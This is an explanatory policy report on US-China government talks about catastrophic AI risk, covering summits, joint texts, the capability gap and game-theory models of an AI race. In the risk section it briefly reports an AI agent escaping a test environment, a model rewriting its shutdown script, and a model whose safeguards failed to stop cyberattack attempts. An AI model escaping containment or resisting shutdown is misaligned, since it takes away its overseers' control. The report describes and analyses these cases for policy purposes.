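# US-China talks on catastrophic AI risk: the case for them, what they could agree, and how it could be checked

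## What are the risks, and what could two governments do about them?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, harm on a very large scale, such as an epidemic, a long failure of a country's power grid, or a war. The United States and China account for most of the world's advanced AI development, and they compete over it for commercial and military advantage. Both governments have nonetheless acknowledged the danger. In 2023 they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control among its concerns (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). In May 2026 their presidents agreed to open government-to-government talks on these risks (the AI dialogue), and in September the two sides agreed on a line for warning each other of serious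 AI incidents (the incident channel).

### Models, compute and open weights

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers until it can write text or software, or operate a computer, well enough to be useful. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late 2026.

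Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which analysts measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released that July, is more than a hundred times larger, though Epoch AI labels it speculative. A single chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need over a century to train DeepSeek-R1. Developers therefore train models in data centres, on thousands of chips at once. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents.

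Developers release finished models in two main ways. A closed model stays on the company's servers and customers send it requests, so the company can refuse some of them or cut a user off. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions two benefits of openness, easier collaboration and the freedom to adapt a model to one's own needs. But users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop it from giving dangerous help. Closed models have weak safeguards too, and people regularly find ways around them. However, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a company can patch a closed model, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

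### Four forms of risk

The first danger is misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. In biology, a model might help someone with little training grow a dangerous pathogen by providing troubleshooting that would otherwise require an experienced scientist. Researchers call the added chance of success "uplift" and disagree about how large it is today. Evidence is easier to gather in cyber security. In July 2026, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed it in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards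 did not prevent the attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and badly protected targets.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. In the closest case so far, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Defenders contained it with the help of an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Chinese models have shown warning signs too. The safety group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time in tests without the provider's filters, and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). These results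 suggest that the model tends to resist shutdown, but they don't show that its operators would be unable to switch it off.

A third form of risk is an AI error in a military or nuclear decision. For example, software that sorts radar and satellite data could label a scientific rocket as an incoming missile, leaving a commander ten minutes to decide whether to believe it. If people rely on the model when it is wrong, it can cause harm even if nobody intends it and the model has no goals of its own.

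The last form also begins with a mistake, which the other country may take for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test and into the computers of a Chinese grid operator. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it was deliberate. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that under strategic distrust governments may lack the time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate act, and may retaliate against an accident. That distrust was evident in 2026, when China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned the model internally.

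Officials might also discuss risks beyond these four. The International AI Safety Report, whose categories Xiao borrows, includes systemic risks, such as effects on employment and children. Xiao thinks the two governments may find it easiest to show goodwill on these. These problems are serious but mostly slow, and they call for a different kind of cooperation than a pathogen or a false alarm would.

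### Who leads, and by how much

American companies lead in AI, and every model at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Estimates from the autumn are similar. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. In November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and estimated that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute. The gap may soon widen because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another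 (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

Six to nine months is a fair summary, but it averages over very uneven abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, ranked fourth in the world on one general index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In Moonshot's own comparison, it beat both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on long coding tasks but scored 38 on a test of scientific computing where Astra scored 68. In cyber tests, UK AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier on short, narrow tasks. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28 or 29. Chinese models seem to be closer to American ones on individual parts of an attack than on a complete attack. The public comparisons may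 also overstate how close they are, since CAISI counted only publicly released models and American companies do not release everything they have.

For catastrophic risk, the gap is best understood as a delay. A dangerous ability tends to appear first in a closed American model, where the developer can watch how people use it. Some months later it appears in a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For example, four closed models had already completed the simulated network attack when Kimi K3 did, and Moonshot had scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for that same month. American safeguards on American models therefore delay wider access to dangerous abilities, but not for long.

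This is also why the two countries' release strategies matter. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all of China's models are open, because Chinese developers want them embedded in technical infrastructure at home and abroad. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, and sometimes withhold them. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos to the public after the model found previously unknown software flaws, and in July the US government was still limiting a later version to approved American users.

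The contrast between the two countries is less stark than it first looks. Washington does not restrict American open-weight models and officially encourages them, and OpenAI released one in 2025. China has begun to attach conditions to openness. Xi Jinping called in July for the world to encourage open source, but Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the same speech demanded security and controllability, and argues that Beijing has yet to decide on the balance. In October the government proposed export controls on AI, which The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted as a signal that it can stop the outflow if it chooses. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that it would approve online service and the release of weights separately, so a model approved for online service will not automatically qualify for release.

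### A ladder of coordination

Two governments can address these dangers through the steps below, which run from the lightest commitment, a conversation, to the heaviest, an inspection.

| Rung | An example in AI | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | American and Chinese testers compare methods for finding out whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens. | A little trust that the other side will not exploit what it learns |
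| Warning of incidents | One government tells the other that an AI agent has escaped from a test and may reach its networks. | Trust that the warning is honest, as there is little time to check it |
| Parallel statements of policy | Each president declares that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. | Little trust, and no evidence or treaty |
| Agreed limits | Both governments promise to stop companies from publishing the weights of models that give strong help with biological weapons. | A good deal of trust, or independent evidence |
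| Verified limits | Both governments cap the compute in any one training run and let inspectors check data centres. | Evidence and, in practice, a treaty or an equally detailed written agreement |

The third rung, parallel statements, already has a precedent. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but that each had its own reasons for the policy and would have followed it anyway. Parallel statements are therefore easy to make and fairly robust, but their reach is limited because a government gives up nothing it values by announcing what it already meant to do.

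Agreed limits work differently because each side holds back on the condition that the other does, so each could gain by cheating and has reason to suspect the other of it. Verification (any process that gives one party evidence of whether another is keeping an agreement) can make up for missing trust, so this top rung requires less trust than the one below it, but far more access. Inspectors need a legal right to enter buildings, companies need an obligation to admit them, and somebody has to settle disputes about what they find. Leaders can make a promise in a joint statement, but they would struggle to fit all these arrangements into one.

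Supporters of talks disagree about how ambitious they should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practice, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other about urgent events, and they rule out a binding treaty. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and would modestly constrain America's. Xiao proposes a modest start, with emergency contact points between agencies, but would also explore voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The cautious position has some historical support. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations during the Cold War, when they agreed on little else.

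Its weakness is that the lower rungs suit some of the four risks much better than others. A prompt and believable warning could stop a government from misreading an accident, without either side having to limit anything. Open-weight models are harder to address this way. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint research on making them safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem, but they don't want Washington to use the talks to press China to restrict them. If the problem stays unsolved, only a limit, adopted by each country separately or agreed by both, would stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, however much information the two governments shared about it.

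### Track 1 and Track 2

The AI dialogue is what diplomats call Track 1, meaning talks between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, who can speak more freely because they can't make such commitments. The best-known Track 2 forum in this field is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. One meeting, in Beijing, produced a statement of red lines for AI systems, including that they should not replicate without human help or deceive regulators. These red lines are in substance agreed limits, the fourth rung of the ladder, but they bind no government.

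Official talks have the authority that Track 2 lacks, but they can be short of technical expertise. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments hold the power to act on it. A similar gap appeared between the two delegations when officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The American team consisted of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign-policy officials, and by MacCarthy and Schonander's account the discussion drifted from AI risk into politics and trade. Track 2 could supply the missing expertise, but its meetings have become harder to hold. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and asks for venues, online or in third countries, where taking part would not make later travel harder.

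## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have made commitments to each other about AI risk in public statements, but have published no signed bilateral agreement on it. Both governments acknowledge two of these commitments. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel. American officials have described further agreements, most importantly on military uses of AI, but the Chinese accounts of the same meetings do not include them.

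### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Declaration, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. On AI, they agreed only that their governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced systems. This gave officials on both sides permission to meet, and Chinese diplomats were still citing the San Francisco "consensus" the following spring.

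The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the first formal talks on AI between the two governments. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI chips. The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or rules, and Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* later compared it to setting up the table. Each government issued its own summary. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both indicated that they wanted to continue.

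The delegations did not match because the two governments wanted different things from the meeting. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, it made sense for Beijing to send diplomats, and the drift into politics and trade that MacCarthy and Schonander describe was partly what the Chinese team wanted. The mismatch was also less complete than their account implies, because China's science ministry, internet regulator and industry ministry took part in a supporting role, so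 people with technical knowledge were available even though they did not run the meeting.

The governments also disagreed about who should write the rules for AI worldwide. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, with rules and standards based on broad consensus among countries. The United States did not endorse this, and was wary of even the words "rules" and "standards". The two governments could still talk, but the disagreement made it harder to write a joint text on general principles.

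Biden and Xi had more success on the narrower subject of nuclear weapons. The White House announced that at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use them. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. Chinese specialists treat the matter as settled. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion in May 2026, includes proposals by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University to build on the "existing" consensus, for instance by bringing in Britain, France and Russia.

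The Geneva talks may deserve less credit for producing the Lima statement than the survey gives them, since each side had its own reasons for the policy. But officials who had already met to discuss AI were presumably better placed to arrange the statement.

The statement is also limited to the final decision, which leaves both armed forces free to use AI in the systems used to detect an attack. A false alarm from such a system could therefore lead to a nuclear war even if both countries complied with the statement. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, and proposes that the two governments instead agree on red lines and on more detailed, operational ways to assess and control the risk. Neither government has announced any such agreement.

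### The gap after Lima, and the alarm over Mythos

After the Geneva talks, the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but officials did not formally discuss AI risk again until September 2026. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. Many people expected Donald Trump's administration to restart the talks, but Geopolitechs describes it as lukewarm about them, with AI negotiations mostly about chip exports and access to compute.

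Washington seems to have been more reluctant than Beijing. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official talks. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Both spoke months before the American side confirmed any talks, but neither spoke for the Chinese government, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted.

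Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April, soon came up in both countries' discussions of US-China relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later became the administration's main spokesman on the dialogue, told CNBC in May that Mythos was a sudden jump in power and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He also announced in the interview that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and draw up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. In Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign-policy think tank, published an essay on 13 May that cited Mythos as an example of why AI risk had become a global problem.

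Mythos probably explains why the United States changed its mind when it did, though the evidence is circumstantial and neither government has officially given the model as its reason. It also fits the purpose Bessent described, because a government worried about criminals with Mythos-like tools also had to consider Chinese open-weight models, which gave it a reason to talk to Beijing. Mythos explains China's interest less well, since that was already visible in January.

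### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China first officially announced an AI dialogue on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch talks between their governments. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs wrote about Guo's statement, though it had published a fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), before Guo spoke.

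On the American side, confirmation came from Trump and Bessent in television interviews. Asked by Fox News about guardrails, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed them and that he wanted some, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was much more positive. He ranked the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, and expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

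The two sides had also hinted at different agendas. Bessent spoke of stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. China's announcement set no scope, but before the summit Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and for both countries to "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue* interpreted this as leaving room for a wider range of safety issues. Bessent's agenda would put more pressure on China, because Chinese companies prefer to release open-weight models.

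The May summit also showed that one government's summary is weak evidence of what both have agreed. The White House fact sheet listed common positions on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that Chinese statements affirmed neither.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks began about four months after the summit, well behind Bessent's schedule. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. They did so in New York, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times'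 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

This was the first AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism, but the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. The ministry's spokesman described the agenda on tariffs, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, and reported several points of consensus. On AI, he said only that the dialogue had taken place. Holding it within the trade consultations gave it a regular place in the calendar and the attention of senior officials. But it also put officials who mainly dealt with tariffs and purchases in charge of it, and made it easier for a trade dispute to disrupt it.

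After Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September, both governments published texts on AI. The American version is in the White House fact sheet, and the Chinese version comes from the State Council, China's cabinet. This is the best-supported part of the record since Lima because the two versions can be compared, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) does.

| Point | White House | State Council |
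|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it. | The two sides agree on its establishment. |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

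In substance, both texts provide for a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, another exchange in the autumn, and a channel for incidents. Neither limits any model, company or use of AI. They cover only the two lowest rungs of the ladder in the previous section, exchanging information and warning of incidents. The governments have committed to set up arrangements for both, but the details are still missing.

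The difference in names matters little, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump had proposed it as a new name because he disliked the old one. In technical writing the word usually means AI far more capable than people, and on that reading the American text would cover only systems that may not exist yet. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The State Council's text does not use it, and neither does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) from Xinhua, the official news agency. This is a simple example of one side announcing an agreement that the other did not put into practice.

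The word "risks", which both September texts use, leaves more room for disagreement. Bessent had spoken of dangerous models reaching non-state actors. A Chinese commentary on the new dialogue, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) (roughly, "Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), lists disinformation, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. It also suggests work on safety assessment and on handling sudden hazards, so it does not exclude catastrophic risk. But officials could spend a whole session on disinformation, data leaks and discrimination, and meet the terms of both texts without mentioning pathogens, power grids or loss of control.

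The Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between the two armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the two sides agreed to sign the memorandum, not that they signed it, and says the Chinese statement gave few details. The memorandum concerns military crises in general. It could help if an AI error set off an alarm, but neither government presented it as an agreement on AI.

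### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

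The September texts do not mention testing before release, so that proposal was new. It would matter most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. However, Bessent said only that he expected to discuss it. The incident channel had a firmer basis because both presidents had agreed to it, but the two sides still expected to establish it, according to Newsroom America's summary of the Treasury's text, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

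The Chinese report of the same speech, published by Xinhua, was more cautious. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) included Bessent's remarks about shared risks and misunderstanding, but not those about pre-release testing or the channel. They also described the two countries as "currently establishing" the dialogue, whereas Bessent said it had begun, according to the American summary. The omissions may mean nothing, since the article was short and covered a gala dinner with several speakers.

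Some evidence suggests that a Chinese delegation would be willing to discuss testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, supports a mutual exchange on methods of evaluating models. She objects to China "being folded passively" into review or compliance systems that the United States defines alone. Her objection would cover an American demand that Chinese companies pass American tests, but Bessent's phrase, "exchange best practices", is closer to the exchange she supports. Cai does not speak for the government, however, and the official Chinese texts of September and November do not mention testing.

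### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi's third meeting that year was in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they held hands and hugged briefly. But the disputes over AI chips remained open, and Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not present this as an agreement. It does report that "the two sides" agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The remarks it reports from Trump are about relations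 in general and Taiwan.

Trump went further in an interview with NBC on the day of the meeting. He said both leaders took a strong interest in superintelligence and thought it good to have at least some minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase "minimum guardrails", which headlines reported as an agreement, to this interview. Its first-hand source is therefore one participant's description of a conversation. The Chinese account contains nothing like it, and until the guardrails are defined, nobody can tell whether either country is keeping to them.

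On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong rules meant to control or suppress superintelligence and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. The same contrast had appeared in Washington in September, when ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone.

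The difference in tone has mattered little so far because neither leader has publicly asked the other to accept a limit. Xi asked for communication and coordination, and Trump has accepted a dialogue and a channel that provide both. An American president can object to regulation and still want to know when a Chinese AI agent has escaped. The disagreement would become a serious obstacle if the two governments tried to agree on limits for companies, such as a rule against publishing the weights of certain models. Trump's statement suggests he would refuse such a rule. It is unclear whether Xi would accept one, since a general call for safety requires nothing of China.

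Bessent made the most ambitious claim about Shenzhen the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He called this very important and insisted that competition between the countries would not affect it.

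If both governments confirmed it, this would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But Bessent gave several descriptions of it in one interview, and they differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a warship's software shot down an approaching drone without waiting for an order, it would break the first version but probably not the other two, because a single interception is hardly a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a list of several hundred in a minute.

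The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and it is unclear whether Beijing has confirmed one since. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but Bessent may have read a military meaning into a general remark. The leaders may also have discussed the subject in more detail than Beijing chose to publish. After Lima, the White House published a specific sentence, which Chinese specialists have since used as common ground. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview with Bessent, the treasury secretary, whose department does not command any forces. Until an official text appears, the military understanding is best treated as an American claim.

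### Did the November session take place?

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue for the autumn. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting and the Reuters report of Bessent's interview don't mention a separate session of officials, and no available account says whether one took place before the end of the month.

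A delay would be unsurprising, because the first round took place at least two months later than Bessent had expected. The governments might also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the September texts do not specify who has to take part, so the conversation would satisfy their wording. But it would be a poor substitute, because two presidents with trade, Taiwan and Iran on their agenda cannot compare methods for testing models or decide who receives alerts.

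Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's report lists tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce as the business left for that meeting, and does not mention AI.

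## Why would rivals in a race cooperate?

Rivals have reason to hold back if both believe the added danger of a race outweighs the prize for winning, and if each has good evidence that the other will hold back too. If they think the danger is small, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, which limits neither. Several arguments for talking hold even if the two countries never agree on a limit.

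### The security dilemma

A government that arms to protect itself can frighten its rival into arming too, and both may end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note that the dilemma is especially likely when outsiders can't tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones.

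AI can usually serve both defense and attack. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help engineers protect a power grid or help hackers shut it down, and a foreign government that learns of the model cannot tell which its owner intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and its abilities are harder to measure. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and in a crisis both might expect to win.

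*China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises similar arguments that Chinese scholars made around the May summit. Cai Cuihong argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the more insecurity both may create, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Xiao Qian objects to the idea of an "AI race" because she thinks it hides how interconnected AI development is, weakens the incentive to be careful and adds to mistrust. In September, she gave the reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example. After its release, Washington debated whether Chinese companies had copied American models, Bessent floated sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards.

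This is good evidence that mistrust leads to more mistrust, but weaker evidence that racing is a mistake, because a country might reasonably accept more tension in return for a large lead. Settling that question requires comparing what each side gains and risks, and game theory provides a way to do so.

### Two kinds of game

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had stayed silent. If the AI race worked this way, each country would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Reassurance would not help, because each country would gain more from racing if its rival held back.

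In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. The usual example is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help goes hungry. It is a stable outcome for both to hunt the stag, or for both to chase rabbits. Which one happens depends on what each hunter expects the other to do, so credible evidence about the other's plans can change the result.

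### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers, only to show how one game can turn into the other. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to restrain their AI development. A catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by D, measured in the same units as the benefits.

| Choices | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
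| Both restrain | 50 each | 2% | 50 − 0.02D each |
| One races | 90 to the racer, 10 to its rival | 14% | 90 − 0.14D and 10 − 0.14D |
| Both race | 45 each | 20% | 45 − 0.20D each |

With three different values of D, one country's payoffs are:

| Outcome for this country | D = 100 | D = 400 | D = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 48 | 42 | 34 |
| It races alone | 76 | 34 | −22 |
| It restrains alone | −4 | −46 | −102 |
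| Both race | 25 | −35 | −115 |

When D is 100, a country does better by racing whether its rival restrains (76 against 48) or races (25 against −4). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 25 each, although each would get 48 if both restrained.

When D is 400, a country does better to restrain if its rival restrains (42 against 34) and to race if its rival races (−35 against −46). This is an assurance game, and the country's choice depends on the probability p it assigns to its rival restraining. Compared with racing, restraint gains 8 if the rival restrains and loses 11 if it doesn't, so restraint is worthwhile when 8p is greater than 11(1 − p), or when p is above 11/19 (about 58%).

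When D is 800, restraint is better in both cases (34 against −22, and −102 against −115). Neither country needs to trust the other.

The game first changes at a D of about 333, where the extra 40 points from racing alone equal the expected loss from the extra 12 percentage points of risk. It changes again at about 583. Between those values, the confidence required falls from 88% at a D of 350 to 20% at a D of 500. Two governments can therefore make restraint easier by trusting each other more or by taking the danger more seriously, and shared test results might help with the latter.

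Fear of the rival raises the confidence each country needs that the other will cooperate. If losing the race meant domination by the other country, the loser's benefit might be −30 instead of 10. At a D of 400 the game would still be an assurance game, but the confidence required would rise from 58% to 86%.

The result also depends heavily on how much danger racing adds. If an official thinks that racing alone adds two percentage points of risk, rather than 12, D would have to reach 2,000 before restraint made sense, even if the rival were certain to show restraint. Nobody knows the true figure, and the two governments may estimate it differently.

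The example leaves out the American lead, which would make the two countries' gains from racing alone unequal. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies do most of the racing. It also has each country choose only once, without knowing the other's choice. If each side could immediately see the other start to race and respond by racing too, a lone racer would soon be in the bottom row of the table, with −35 instead of 34. Real governments would take longer to notice, and the first to race would keep any head start it had gained in the meantime.

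### What published models find

Abraham and colleagues reach the same division with a simpler model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military work. Racing raises a country's chance of getting there first. If the expected gain from that is larger than the shared harm expected from a riskier AGI, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. Restraint is never the better choice against a racing rival, because in their model one racer creates as much danger as two.

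Countries that face the same choice repeatedly may cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, for fear that cheating will set off a permanent race. But AGI would arrive only once, and whoever got there first would have little to fear from later punishment. This kind of cooperation is therefore easiest while AGI seems distant and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, which is a reason to start talks early.

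A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also support restraint. People who favour the race expect superintelligence to overpower any rival's armed forces. But a system that powerful would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control, and a rival might attack to prevent its completion. The argument is strong against anyone who expects such a decisive weapon. It is much weaker against the more common American position that the United States should simply keep a general technological advantage, which the paper distinguishes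 from racing to superintelligence.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that governments care more about their capability relative to a rival's than about absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and losing control of AI is a later one. On that assumption, each country cuts safety to the minimum. The disagreement is about what governments value, so mathematics can't resolve it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, believe that leaders are coming to see the danger as larger. But the American polls and open letters they cite reveal little about what Chinese leaders think.

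### More racers and more information

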